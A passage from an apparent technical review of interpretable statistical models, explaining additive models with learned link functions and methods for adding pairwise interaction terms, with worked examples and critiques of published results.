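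With two or more active features, a flexible link does not make the curves' shapes arbitrary. Suppose two smooth models with increasing links make identical predictions from the additive scores s and t. Then t = H(s) for some function H. Because t is additive, its mixed derivative is zero, so the mixed-derivative formula gives H″(s)fⱼ′(xⱼ)fₖ′(xₖ) = 0. Wherever both curves slope, H″ is therefore zero, and t is only a shifted and rescaled copy of s. With only one active feature, the curve's shape is arbitrary, because F(f₁(x₁)) is a single function that one can split between link and curve in any number of ways. Concurvity can still make the individual curves uncertain in real data, whether or not the link is learned.

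A strictly increasing link also keeps cases in the order of their scores, so replacing one such link with another can't change a model's AUC if the curves stay the same. It can only make the predicted probabilities more or less accurate. If a learned link improves the AUC, the improvement comes from the curves changing shape when the modeller refits them.

### Links that rise and fall

Without the requirement that F increase, a link can express far more. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present and 0 otherwise. Let each feature add 1 to the score. The link F(s) = s(2 − s) then gives the right answer in every case:

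| Features present | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One of the two | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |

Both curves rise, but adding either feature raises the prediction if the other is absent and lowers it if the other is present. The plots therefore no longer show the direction of any effect. Whether the curves rise or fall is also arbitrary, because turning every curve upside down and mirroring the link function leaves the predictions unchanged.

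With more features, the link can act as a lookup table. If three yes-or-no features add 1, 2 and 4 to the score, each of the eight combinations has its own score from 0 to 7, and a link that can jump freely can assign any prediction to each. The model can then represent every interaction among the three features, but its curves only number the combinations. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* makes the related point that one overall transformation can always capture interactions between specific mutations. The ratio test doesn't rule this out because it assumes smooth curves and a smooth link. It still applies to continuous features and smooth functions wherever the link isn't flat, so even a smooth link that rises and falls can't represent x₁ + x₂x₃.

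Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Sparse Additive Model with Unknown Link Function*, use a neural network as the link and do not say that it must be increasing. They fairly describe the result as "a model between a white box and a black box". A reader can still plot all its parts, but if the link rises over some scores and falls over others, they have to find a case's score before they know whether any feature raises or lowers the prediction.

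A link that changes direction can also be informative. Breiman and Friedman (1982), in *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation*, developed a method that transforms the outcome as well as the features. They tried it on 200 cases in which the outcome was the product of two features spread evenly between −1 and 1. Ordinary logarithms are impossible because half of the values are negative. The method came close to the best solution, which is to take the logarithm of each variable's absolute value. The transformed outcome falls and then rises, which would alert an analyst to the role of the signs. But the sum of the two feature curves determines the outcome's size and not its sign, so it is useless for predicting the outcome itself. Breiman and Friedman's software can force the outcome's transformation to be monotone, and they advise running it without that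 restriction first.

### Checking whether a curved link is enough

An analyst who suspects that a GAM with a standard link misses interactions can use three checks, in order of effort, to see whether a curved link could capture them.

The analyst can plot the outcome against the fitted score by sorting held-out cases by score, dividing them into perhaps 20 groups and plotting each group's average outcome. Chen and colleagues show that, if the model is right, the average outcome at each score is the value of the link F, so the points should lie along F. In the product example, the outcomes are 2.25 above the fit at the lowest and highest scores and 2.25 below it at the two in between, so the points bend upwards, as an exponential link would. Breiman and Friedman drew a similar plot for house prices in 506 districts of Boston, with the transformed price against the sum of 13 curves, and found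 no remaining structure.

A bend in the plot can also come from feature curves that are too inflexible, so it helps to loosen them first. Interactions can also be present without a bend. In Friedman and Stuetzle's product example, both fitted curves are flat, so every case has the same score and there is nothing to plot.

**Test a curved link.** A quick way is to add the square of the fitted score to the model as an extra column. When multiplied out, the square contains the product fⱼfₖ for every pair of features, all with the same weight, which is the pattern that a gently curved link produces. For a single pair, Berrington de González and Cox suggest adding the product of the two fitted curves. In the opening example, this product is +18.56 in the first and last rows and −18.56 in the others, so a weight of 0.121 removes all four errors. (With only four rows, one extra number always can.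 Real data provide a real test.)

If the extra column improves predictions for held-out cases, the next step is to refit the whole model with a curved link. Yuan and colleagues warn that a wrong link can distort the curves, so the old ones should not be kept. In the product example, the step for x₁ is 41% as large as the step for x₂ under the identity link and 30% as large under the exponential link, so even the rate at which the features offset each other was wrong under the identity link.

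An analyst can check whether one link is enough for all the data by splitting the cases into groups with low and high values of one feature and fitting a model with a learned link to each group. If one link is enough, the groups' links may be shifted, but the curves of any two other features should keep the same relative slopes. The function x₁ + x₂x₃ fails this check because x₂ would have about the same slope as x₁ in a group with x₃ near 1, but about three times the slope of x₁ in a group with x₃ near 3.

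Ratios are noisy, especially where the curve in the denominator is nearly flat or the features are strongly related, so the analyst should repeat the fits on resampled data to see how much the ratios vary by chance. Ten features also give 360 combinations to check (45 pairs, each with eight possible third features), and some will look suspicious by chance. It makes sense to begin with third features that experts expect to matter, such as body mass index in the hormone study. Chen and colleagues also point to a formal test of whether a monotone link fits, which Lewbel, Lu and Su published in 2015.

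If a ratio clearly changes, the features involved need a pair term, with or without a learned link. *MoCHI*, a software package for geneticists, fits the link and the pair terms together. Its developers used it to estimate a link and an interaction for each pair of mutations from 3,072 versions of a short stretch of a human gene, made by combining 12 mutations. How the model divides interactions between the link and the pair terms depends partly on how flexible the modeller allows the link to be, since a very flexible link can absorb interactions that belong to particular pairs.

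## Estimating the link function from data

A modeller who doesn't know the link F has to estimate it from the same outcomes as the curves, and some tables don't contain enough information to determine both. In the product example, the outcomes were 1, 2, 10 and 20. Logarithmic curves and an exponential link reproduce them with scores of 0, 0.69, 2.30 and 3.00. Another model adds 1 to the score for the higher value of x₁ and 2 for the higher value of x₂. This gives scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an increasing link that maps them to the four outcomes fits just as well. More rows with the same four combinations of feature values would not show which model is right. If the features vary over a whole range, the data can determine both the link and the curves, up to a shift and a change of scale in the scores.

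### What the data can determine

The shift and the scale stay open because F can undo both. Suppose F(s) = eˢ, and two features contribute 0.4 and 0.6 to a case's score, so that the prediction is e¹ = 2.72. A modeller can halve both curves and add 3 to one of them, which changes the score from 1 to 3.5. With the link F(s) = e^(2(s − 3)), the prediction is still 2.72, and the same holds for every other case. In general, for any positive number a and any constants bⱼ, replacing

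fⱼ(x) by fⱼ(x)/a − bⱼ, and F(s) by F(a(s + b₁ + … + bₚ))

leaves all predictions unchanged.

Horowitz and Mammen fix both the location and the scale of the curves by centring them and requiring their average squares to add up to 1. For example, if two centred curves have average squares of 3 and 1, dividing both curves by 2 gives average squares of 0.75 and 0.25.

They prove that nothing else is arbitrary. Suppose two models make the same predictions, both follow this convention, and all their functions have continuous slopes. If F has a positive slope everywhere and at least two curves are not constant, the two models have identical curves, and identical links over the range of scores that occur. The proof relies on the ratio of two features' effects, from which F cancels, and it doubles as a recipe. Here it is for an outcome equal to x₁x₂, with both features between 1 and 10:

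1. Work out the effects from the predictions. A small increase in x₁ raises the outcome at the rate x₂, and a small increase in x₂ raises it at the rate x₁.
2. Hold x₁ at 1 and vary x₂. The effect of x₂ divided by the effect of x₁ is 1/x₂. This ratio equals f₂′(x₂)/f₁′(1), and f₁′(1) is some fixed number c, so f₂′(x₂) = c/x₂ and f₂ is c times the logarithm of x₂, plus a constant.
3. Hold x₂ at 1 and vary x₁. In the same way, f₁ is c times the logarithm of x₁, plus a constant.
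4. Centre and rescale the curves, which fixes c and the constants. Then plot the predictions against the scores to see F, which is exponential.

The theorem needs its conditions because the recipe divides one feature's effect by another's. With only one active feature, there is no second effect to divide by. Where F is flat, both effects are zero and their ratio is undefined. To recover the functions from data, Horowitz and Mammen also assume that every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring. Yes-or-no features, as in the four-row example, break this assumption, and so does exact concurvity.

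### How quickly the estimates improve

Horowitz and Mammen estimate all the functions together by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty on roughness. Their penalty combines first and second derivatives so that models with the same predictions always receive the same penalty. An ordinary roughness penalty, which uses only second derivatives, would not work here. If F is a straight line, a modeller can divide every curve by 1,000 and make F 1,000 times as steep without changing the predictions. The curves' squared second derivatives then shrink by a factor of a million, so even very wiggly curves incur almost no penalty.

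If F and the curves have k derivatives (at least two), the typical error in each of them shrinks in proportion to n^(−k/(2k+1)), where n is the number of cases. For k = 2 this is n^(−2/5), the rate that Stone found for additive models without a link. Ten times as much data then cuts the error to 40% of its former size, so an error of 0.10 with 1,000 cases would become about 0.04 with 10,000. With three derivatives, each tenfold increase cuts the error to 37%.

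Having to estimate the link F doesn't slow the rate of convergence. The rate can't be faster than with a known link, since not knowing F can't make the task easier. It can be just as fast because F is also a function of one variable, the score, and every case helps to estimate it, whatever its features. If the slope of F is bounded, F also multiplies errors in the score by at most a constant. For example, if the slope is at most 3, an error of 0.01 in the score changes the prediction by at most 0.03, and an error of 0.01 in F adds at most another 0.01. These constants make the error larger, but they don't change how it depends on n.

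The theorem concerns the average error over the range of a feature. The largest error anywhere on the curve can shrink more slowly when the link is unknown. Horowitz and Mammen note that with two features, and two derivatives for F and the curves, no method can make this error shrink faster than about n^(−4/11). Halving the error at that rate takes 6.7 times as much data, compared with 5.7 times at n^(−2/5). If F has a third derivative, the unknown link no longer slows the rate.

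They also ran a small simulation with two features. The theory predicted that increasing the number of cases from 400 to 900 would reduce squared errors to 52% of their old values. At the middle of three penalty settings, the errors fell somewhat less, to 59% and 63% for the two curves and 69% for the link. The true link was a straight line, so the simulation does not test how well the method estimates a curved one.

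A convergence rate does not determine the size of the error, so an unknown link could still multiply the error by a constant. Horowitz and Mammen (2007), in *Oracle-Efficient Nonparametric Estimation of an Additive Model with an Unknown Link Function* (final version 2011), show that this does not happen in large samples. Their estimate of each curve has the same limiting distribution as it would if F and all the other curves were known. Horowitz and Mammen (2004), in *Nonparametric Estimation of an Additive Model with a Link Function*, had proved a similar result for models with a known link, and the newer estimator matches the older one in the limit.

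The method first produces deliberately wiggly estimates of all the curves, which have little systematic error but a lot of random error. It then adjusts one curve at a time, smoothing over many cases, which averages out most of the random error. The limiting distribution of the final estimates is normal with a known formula, so the modeller can draw confidence bands around the curves, which is very difficult with the penalised estimates.

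Horowitz and Mammen tested their two-stage method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 500 yes-or-no outcomes, a logistic link and two identical, strongly bent curves. The average squared error for the first curve was 0.232 after the first stage and 0.137 after the second. An estimator given the true link and the other curve had an error of 0.158. The two-stage method probably had a lower error, despite using less information, because Horowitz and Mammen chose the smoothing settings to minimise their own method's error. An analyst with real data can't do that, because it requires knowing the true curve.

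Computation is the main obstacle. The first stage searches for the best curves among many local optima, and with five features it took so long that Horowitz and Mammen could run only a few repetitions. They suggest starting from an easier method and improving its estimates. They also suggest using the finished plots to simplify the model. If the estimated F is close to a straight line, a plain additive model will probably do. If the curves are close to straight lines, the analyst can replace them with a weighted sum of the features and keep the learned link.

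### Fitting the link and the curves in turn

In practice, most methods alternate between F and the curves, much as backfitting alternates between features. Horowitz and Mammen's penalised version does this with splines, but it failed to converge in quite a few of the simulations that Lin, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Estimation and Computation for the Generalized Additive Models*, ran with it. Lin and colleagues proposed a loop, called GAMUL, in which every step has an explicit formula. When the noise is equally large for all cases, it runs as follows:

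1. Start with rough estimates of F and the curves, for instance from a simpler spline model.
2. For every case, compute the score s, the prediction F(s) and the slope F′(s).
3. For each feature j, compute the working outcome fⱼ(xⱼ) + (y − F(s))/F′(s). Smooth it against feature j, giving each case the weight F′(s)², and use the result as the new curve.
4. Centre the curves and rescale them to the agreed total size.
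5. Smooth the outcomes against the new scores. The result is the new F.
6. Repeat from step 2 until neither F nor the curves change.

The working outcome converts an error in the prediction into an error in the score. Suppose a case has a prediction of 5 and an outcome of 8, and F has a slope of 2 at its score. The prediction is 3 too low, and raising the score by 3/2 = 1.5 would correct it, so the working outcome is the feature's current contribution plus 1.5. Where F is nearly flat, dividing by the slope greatly magnifies the noise, so these cases contain little information about the curves and the weights give them almost no influence.

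The noise in a yes-or-no outcome depends on its probability p. The variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 2%. Lin and colleagues divide each case's weight by this variance, both when updating the curves and when updating F. With a logistic link, the slope of F is also p(1 − p), and the formulas in step 3 become the working outcomes and weights of an ordinary logistic GAM.

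They developed the method for a Chinese finance company that made smartphone loans and wanted to predict late repayment. The data include the credit score, phone price, loan size and income of 2,160 customers. The estimated link looked quite different from the logistic function, and they concluded that the logistic link was wrong for these data. A plot alone is weak evidence for this, because a flexible link can fit noise and its scale is arbitrary. A lender could convert the predicted probabilities to log-odds and plot them against the model's additive score. If a logistic link is adequate, the points will lie on a straight line, whatever the scale. Comparing the log loss of the flexible-link and logistic models on held-out customers would then show whether any curvature improves predictions.

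Lin and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true functions at the rate n^(−2/5) when the modeller smooths by the right amount. They also show that, for common types of outcome, no method can estimate summaries such as weighted averages of the curves more precisely than theirs in large samples. Their claim that Horowitz and Mammen's model is not very suitable for categorical outcomes seems too strong, given that Horowitz and Mammen tested their oracle method on yes-or-no data. Ignoring the unequal noise in such data makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them.

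Zhang and Lian (2018), in *Partially Linear Additive Models with Unknown Link Functions*, use splines to estimate both the link and the curves. Their method, PLAMUL, also lets the modeller give some features a single weight instead of a curve, which is convenient for yes-or-no features because they have no curve to estimate. The estimated curves and link again converge as fast as an estimate of a function of one variable, and the estimated weights converge faster.

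### Transforming the outcome instead

An older approach leaves out the link and transforms the outcome. Breiman and Friedman look for a function θ of the outcome that a sum of curves can predict as well as possible. They call their algorithm ACE, for alternating conditional expectations, and it minimises the share of the variance of θ(y) that the sum of curves leaves unexplained:

average of (θ(y) − f₁(x₁) − … − fₚ(xₚ))² / variance of θ(y)

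ACE starts with θ(y) = y and fits an additive model to it by backfitting. It then smooths the fitted sum against y to get a new θ, rescales θ to a variance of 1, and repeats the process with the new θ. Without the rescaling, the algorithm could reach a perfect fit by shrinking θ and all the curves to zero.

In one test, Breiman and Friedman generated 200 cases from y = exp(sin x + noise), where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. ACE recovered the correct transformations, a logarithm for y and a sine for x. Over 100 such datasets, the correlation between the transformed variables averaged 0.808, compared with 0.814 for the true transformations, so the repeated smoothing caused hardly any overfitting. The algorithm failed to converge only once in more than a thousand runs.

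If θ is increasing, it resembles the inverse of a link, but the two methods estimate different quantities. A link function applies directly to the mean. In the exponential example, undoing the transformation instead gives e^(sin x), which is the median outcome. The mean is 13% higher because the exponential function stretches positive noise more than negative noise, so an insurer who set premiums from the back-transformed predictions would collect too little.

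ACE also can't learn a link for a yes-or-no outcome, because any function of such an outcome only relabels its two values. Once the algorithm has rescaled θ, transforming the outcome changes nothing, and the result is an additive model with the identity link.

On the Boston house prices, ACE left 11% of the variance unexplained, compared with 20% for the transformations that economists chose by hand in the original analysis. Both figures come from the data used for fitting. They also measure variance in differently transformed prices, and ACE selected its transformation to make the transformed price easy to predict. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much better ACE would predict an actual price.

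AVAS (additivity and variance stabilisation), a related method from 1988, differs from ACE by choosing the outcome transformation that makes the noise equally large at every level of the prediction. If outcomes around 100 typically vary by 10 and outcomes around 200 by 20, that transformation is the logarithm. AVAS reduces two problems with ACE, which can miss the true transformation even when one exists and gives results that depend on how the features are distributed.

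### A neural network as the link

In the model of Yuan and colleagues, GSAMUL, F is a small neural network and the curves are splines. The network has one hidden layer of 5 to 50 units, takes the score as its only input and returns the prediction. Each feature has a group of spline weights αⱼ, and training minimises

average loss + λ(‖α₁‖ + … + ‖αₚ‖)

where ‖αⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of feature j's squared weights. The penalty acts on each group as a whole, so it can remove a feature completely, as SpAM does.

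Yuan and colleagues also require the squares of all the spline weights to add up to 1. Without this rule, training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making the curves tiny and the network correspondingly steep. With it, the penalty favours models whose weight is concentrated on few features. Four features with equal weight have a length of 0.5 each and a total penalty of 2λ, while a single feature has a length of 1 and a penalty of λ.

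A network that fits the same cases as the curves could easily overfit. Yuan and colleagues therefore use training data for the curves and separate validation data for F. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a random batch of training cases and move the spline weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss, holding F fixed.
2. Using these provisional curves, adjust the network to reduce the loss on the validation data.
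3. Return to the spline weights from before step 1 and move them again, this time with the new F.

After training, some useless features may still have small weights, so the modeller needs a threshold and drops features whose weights fall below it. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly split the training data in half, select features in each half, and choose the threshold at which the two selections agree best.

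They prove that the slopes of both loss functions shrink towards zero during training, so the procedure settles. This guarantee is much weaker than those of Horowitz and Mammen or Lin and colleagues, because training can settle on a poor solution and the proof does not show that more data would bring F or the curves closer to the truth.

### GSAMUL on simulated data

Yuan and colleagues used two simulated examples, with features spread evenly between 0 and 1. Example A has two features and the link F(s) = 3 sin(s), and Example B has four features and the link F(s) = e^(0.25s). They ran each method 20 times at each sample size. The table gives average squared errors with 300 and then 1,000 training cases, in units of 0.1 for A and 0.01 for B. SpAM is the only method in the table that doesn't learn the link.

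| Method | A: f₁ | A: f₂ | A: link | B: f₄ | B: link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpAM | 0.393 / 0.406 | 0.460 / 0.477 | 0.035 / 0.024 | 0.122 / 0.977 | 0.043 / 0.019 |
| GAMUL | 0.325 / 0.356 | 0.346 / 0.220 | 0.034 / 0.024 | 0.671 / 0.852 | 0.029 / 0.019 |
| PLAMUL | 0.270 / 0.329 | 0.420 / 0.169 | 0.032 / 0.020 | 0.177 / 0.981 | 0.026 / 0.018 |
| GSAMUL | 0.190 / 0.349 | 0.206 / 0.252 | 0.027 / 0.018 | 0.120 / 0.928 | 0.023 / 0.016 |

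GSAMUL has the lowest error for the link in both examples, but its advantage shrinks as the sample grows. With 1,000 cases, PLAMUL estimates both curves in example A more accurately, so anyone who wants to interpret the curves would prefer it.

Some of the curve errors also rise with more data, which should not happen. GSAMUL's error for f₄ is nearly eight times as large with 1,000 cases as with 300, and the errors for SpAM and PLAMUL rise similarly. The fitted and true curves may not have been on the same scale, which would make the curve errors hard to interpret for every method.

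GSAMUL's lead in estimating the link may have a simpler explanation. GSAMUL fits the link to the validation data, which Yuan and colleagues generated without noise. It could therefore estimate F from exact outcomes, which no real dataset contains.

Both examples are also easy. In example A, the scores lie between −0.67 and 0.83, where the link 3 sin(s) only rises and its slope varies between 2.0 and 3.0. In example B, the slope of the link changes by about a third from the lowest score to the highest. These links create only weak interactions, so the examples hardly test whether a network can find strong ones.

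Yuan and colleagues then added useless features until there were 80 in total. In example A, SpAM, PLAMUL and GSAMUL always selected only the two real features. In example B, GSAMUL found an average of 3.80 of the four real features and wrongly kept 0.35 others, while PLAMUL found 3.75 and wrongly kept 0.40. If these averages also come from 20 runs, GSAMUL found one more real feature than PLAMUL in total.

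### GSAMUL on real data

The real datasets are small: 506 Boston districts with 13 features, 315 people with 12 features for predicting blood retinol levels, and 366 ozone records with 11 features. Yuan and colleagues added 20 useless features to each dataset. They used 40% of the rows for training, 40% for validation and 20% for testing, which leaves about 60 to 100 test rows. The table shows the squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average, with standard deviations in brackets.

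| Method | Boston housing | Plasma retinol | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpAM | 0.237 (0.099) | 1.082 (0.070) | 0.310 (0.056) |
| PLAMUL | 0.219 (0.075) | 1.010 (0.079) | 0.318 (0.058) |
| GSAMUL | 0.201 (0.086) | 0.975 (0.093) | 0.284 (0.047) |

GSAMUL has the lowest error on all three, but its lead over the closest rival is always smaller than either method's standard deviation. This doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, because an average over many splits is more precise than a single result. If each average comes from 20 independent splits, the gaps are 0.7, 1.3 and 1.6 standard errors, which could easily occur by chance. Comparing the methods split by split would give a clearer answer.

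The retinol result means little even if the difference is real. An error of 0.975 is only 2.5% better than ignoring all the features, and the other two methods did worse than that. Yuan and colleagues suggest that smoking may be a key factor because GSAMUL selected it and the other methods did not. But GSAMUL no longer selected it when Yuan and colleagues raised the number of useless features to 500.

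GSAMUL did cope well with useless features. When their number increased from 50 to 500, the error on the Boston data rose only from 0.201 to 0.206. GSAMUL also nearly always kept the same four features: air pollution, the number of rooms, the distance to employment centres and the share of lower-status residents. Four curves and a link are easier to examine than the seven curves that SpAM kept.

The learned link's contribution is less clear. On the Boston data, SpAM, which has an identity link, explained 76% of the variance and GSAMUL explained 80%. The two methods also differ in how they fit and select curves, so part of that gain may not come from F. Retraining GSAMUL with F fixed as a straight line would isolate the link's effect. Yuan and colleagues also leave out black-box models and GAMs with pair terms, so we can't tell whether the link captured most of the interactions in these data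 or almost none.

The GSAMUL paper presents interactions as an advantage of GSAMUL over GAMUL and PLAMUL, which it says cannot represent them. This is a mistake, because any curved link creates interactions, whether the modeller builds it from splines, local averages or a neural network.

Horowitz and Mammen's identification theorem doesn't apply to GSAMUL, because its network isn't constrained to be increasing. A modeller could fix this fairly easily by requiring each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights to have the same sign. This makes the network increasing if the hidden units are increasing functions, as the usual ones are. Lin and colleagues' loop needs a similar restriction in step 5, since smoothing outcomes against scores can produce a curve that dips.

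Learned links have not become standard in GAM software. *neuralGAM* (2025), an R package that fits curves with neural networks, still requires the user to choose a known link. Theory is ahead of the software. Chen and colleagues prove that a modeller can estimate an unknown link even if some features are discrete and some parts of the score depend on several features at once. The estimated link still converges as fast as a function of one variable, while each part of the score converges at the rate for its own number of features. For a function of two features with two derivatives, that rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

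## Adding selected pairs of features

A learned link bends every prediction in the same way. If only two features interact, such as debt and missed payments, a modeller can instead keep a standard link and give that pair a function of its own:

prediction = F(b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ))

The last sum runs over the selected pairs of features. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) call this model a GA2M in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. In their example, the outcome is log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The logarithm splits into 2 log x₁ + log x₃, so with the identity link only x₂ and x₃ need a pair term.

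Choosing which pairs to add is the hard part. Thirty features form 435 pairs. With ten bins per feature, the single-feature curves have 300 heights to estimate and the pair terms have 43,500, far more than a few thousand rows of data can determine. A person would also struggle to read 435 extra plots.

### How FAST ranks the pairs

The thorough method adds the most useful pair, refits the whole model and searches again. This takes too long on large tables, so Lou and colleagues proposed a shortcut built around a quick ranking method called FAST:

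1. Fit the single-feature curves with boosted trees until they stop improving, then freeze them and compute the residuals.
2. Take one pair and cut each feature's range at one point. The two cuts divide the cases into four quadrants.
3. Average the residuals in each quadrant and compute the score n₁m₁² + n₂m₂² + n₃m₃² + n₄m₄², where n is the number of cases in a quadrant and m is their average residual. This is how much the four averages would reduce the sum of squared residuals. Try every combination of cuts and keep the highest score.
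4. Do the same for every pair, and select the K pairs with the highest scores.
5. Fit the selected pair terms to the residuals by boosting. Each small tree cuts one feature once and then cuts the other feature separately on either side.

In the earlier four-row product example, the best additive fit leaves residuals of +2.25, −2.25, −2.25 and +2.25. A cut on either feature alone gives two groups whose residuals each average zero. Cutting on both features puts each row in its own quadrant, and the score is 4 × 2.25² = 20.25, which is the entire squared error of the additive fit.

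FAST is quick because it goes through the data only once per pair, adding up the residuals in each cell of a small grid. Running totals then give the average for any quadrant. On 10,000 synthetic cases with ten features, it ranked all 45 pairs in under a second. Grove, a more accurate method that trains models with and without each interaction, took almost a week. FAST ranked ten of the 11 interacting pairs in the true formula at the top but put a false pair above the eleventh. Ranking gets much harder with more features. With 100 features and 4,950 pairs, FAST needed about a million cases to rank the pairs reasonably well.

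### Pairs that FAST misses

Four quadrants are too coarse for some patterns. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) tested the term sin(πx₅) · sin(πx₆), whose positive and negative patches alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Every quadrant contains patches of both signs, so the term averages close to zero in each. When the features had correlations of 0.5, FAST missed this pair and another sine-based pair.

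Hu and colleagues replaced the quadrants with small trees that fit a flexible curve in each leaf. They also repeated the ranking after fitting the first pairs, because weak interactions are easier to find once the strong ones are in the model. With 50,000 cases, their model's average squared error was 0.286, compared with 0.505 for an EBM that used FAST, and noise accounts for 0.25 of each.

Freezing the curves in step 1 can also make an EBM less accurate when features are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated, their product resembles the square of either feature, so the single-feature curves absorb part of the interaction. An EBM can't correct those curves later, whereas Hu and colleagues' method alternates between refitting the curves and the pair terms. In another of their simulations, every method found all 45 true pairs, but with correlated features the EBM's squared error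 was 0.891 and their method's was 0.318. With uncorrelated features, the errors were almost equal, at 0.320 and 0.307.

Selecting different pairs may hardly affect accuracy. On data from a million mortgages, FAST missed two of the four pairs that the newer method ranked highest, including the pairing of unemployment with credit score, but the AUCs were 0.853 and 0.856. So a pair's absence from an EBM is weak evidence that its features don't interact.

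Some software narrows the search in advance. GAMI-Net, which builds curves and pair terms from neural networks, considers a pair only if the model already includes a single-feature curve for at least one of the two features. This rule would exclude the pair in Friedman and Stuetzle's product example, because both single-feature curves are flat.

FAST can also select too many pairs. Lou and colleagues made an irrelevant feature, x₆, correlate at 0.95 with x₁, which interacts with x₂. FAST then selected the false pair of x₂ and x₆. When boosting fitted this pair alongside the true one, the false pair's weight soon shrank, so a modeller can remove such pairs after training by looking for small terms.

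### The first results

Lou and colleagues compared GAMs, GA2Ms and random forests on ten datasets. These are six of their results, with typical errors for the first two datasets and percentages of wrong predictions for the rest:

| Dataset | GAM | GAM with pair terms | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole (telecommunications) | 21.62 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
| California Housing | 5.76 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
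| Letters | 17.84 | 8.62 | 6.16 |
| Gisette (5,000 features) | 3.95 | 2.91 | 3.25 |
| Spam emails | 5.09 | 4.78 | 4.76 |
| Physics | 28.83 | 28.20 | 28.48 |

On average, pair terms reduced the GAM's error by 16% on the five regression datasets and 19% on the five classification datasets, nearly as much as random forests did (17% and 21%). Much of the average reduction comes from Pole and Letters, where the error halved. On the other eight datasets, the error fell by 2% to 26%.

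These models were also far from readable, because Lou and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 pairs in each. On Pole, 1,000 random pairs gave an error of 11.37, almost as good as with FAST's pairs, but Pole has only 1,128 pairs, so the random selection included most of them. Gisette is a better test of the ranking because it has over 12 million pairs. There, random pairs reduced the error from 3.95% to 3.53%, and FAST's pairs reduced it to 2.91%. The study showed that functions of one and two features can predict almost as well as a random forest, but it did not show that a few pairs are enough.

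### Reading a heat map

Software draws a pair term as a heat map, with one feature along each axis and colour showing the term's contribution to the score. To find the combined contribution of the two features for a given case, a reader looks up the cell for its two values and adds that cell's contribution to those from the two single-feature curves. If the rows of the map differ only by a constant shift, the two features do not interact on the scale of the score. An interaction appears as a change in pattern between rows, for example when the colour gets warmer from left to right in the top row and cooler in the bottom row.

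A cell in a heat map usually contains fewer cases than a bin in a single-feature curve. A thousand cases spread evenly over a ten-by-ten map leave ten per cell, compared with 100 per bin for a single feature with ten bins. If the features are correlated, some corners of the map may contain no cases, but the software still colours them. A count of the cases in each cell is therefore even more useful than a histogram is for a curve.

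### Single-feature effects hidden in pair terms

A heat map can also contain effects that belong in the curves. Take the earlier lender, in the version where borrowers with both high debt and a missed payment default at 80%. The log-odds for the four groups are −2.20, −1.10, −1.10 and +1.39. The three models below all give these predictions, apart from rounding:

| Part of the model | A | B | C (purified) |
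|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | −2.20 | −0.75 |
| Debt curve, low / high | 0 / 0 | 0 / +1.10 | −0.90 / +0.90 |
| Missed-payment curve, no / yes | 0 / 0 | 0 / +1.10 | −0.90 / +0.90 |
| Pair term: low debt, none missed | −2.20 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Pair term: high debt, none missed | −1.10 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Pair term: low debt, missed | −1.10 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Pair term: high debt, missed | +1.39 | +1.39 | +0.35 |

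Someone who looked only at the curves in model A would conclude that neither debt nor missed payments matter. In model B, high debt adds 1.10, and the pair term applies only to borrowers with both problems. In model C, high debt adds 1.79 on average, and the pair term contains only what no sum of single-feature curves could represent.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, recommend always reporting version C. They call the conversion purification, and it works as follows:

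1. Average each row of the pair term, weighting each cell by its number of cases.
2. Subtract that average from the row and add it to the curve of the feature whose value defines the row.
3. Do the same for the columns, and repeat both steps until every row and column averages zero.
4. Centre the curves by moving their averages into the constant.

Each step subtracts an amount in one place and adds it in another, so no prediction changes. In model B with four equally large groups, the row for borrowers with a missed payment contains 0 and 1.39, which average 0.69. Moving 0.69 to the missed-payment curve raises its step from 1.10 to 1.79. Moving the column averages in the same way adjusts the debt curve. One pass is enough if the groups have equal weights; otherwise, each further round at least halves the amount left to move.

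The purified curves depend on the mix of borrowers in the data. High debt adds 1.10 for borrowers without a missed payment and 2.48 for those with one. The average is 1.79 if the two groups are equally large, but 1.24 if only one in ten borrowers at every level of debt has missed a payment. Two lenders with identical models can therefore publish different debt curves, so anyone who reports a purified curve should also state which data they used for the weights.

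Lengerich and colleagues found that purification changed the plots of real models substantially. Before purification, the map of latitude and longitude in a model of California house prices, built from two-level boosted trees, showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification moves less in an EBM because the EBM fits the single-feature curves first, but in an intensive-care EBM the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, still changed noticeably. Microsoft's package includes code for purification, but Hu and colleagues note that EBM training does not apply it. Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to constrain the terms during training so that a pair term cannot absorb single-feature effects.

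### Several curves for one feature

Even after purification, the effect of a feature with many pair terms is spread over many plots. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which replace the heat maps with curves. Each feature can have several, and simple conditions on the other features determine which one applies.

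For hourly bike rentals, a CALM uses one curve for the hour of the day on working days and another on days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction, while the day-off curve subtracts 122. An ordinary GAM averages the two patterns, and a GA2M adds a heat map for hour and type of day.

Training has four steps:

1. Train a black-box model, by default XGBoost.
2. Measure how much each feature's effect in that model varies from case to case. If it varies a lot, grow a small tree that divides the cases into groups with more similar effects. The default depth of two allows up to four curves per feature.
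3. Add the trees one at a time, most useful first, and stop when the next would explain less than 1% more of the variation in the black box's predictions. This removes duplicates, since an interaction between hour and temperature can produce a tree for each.
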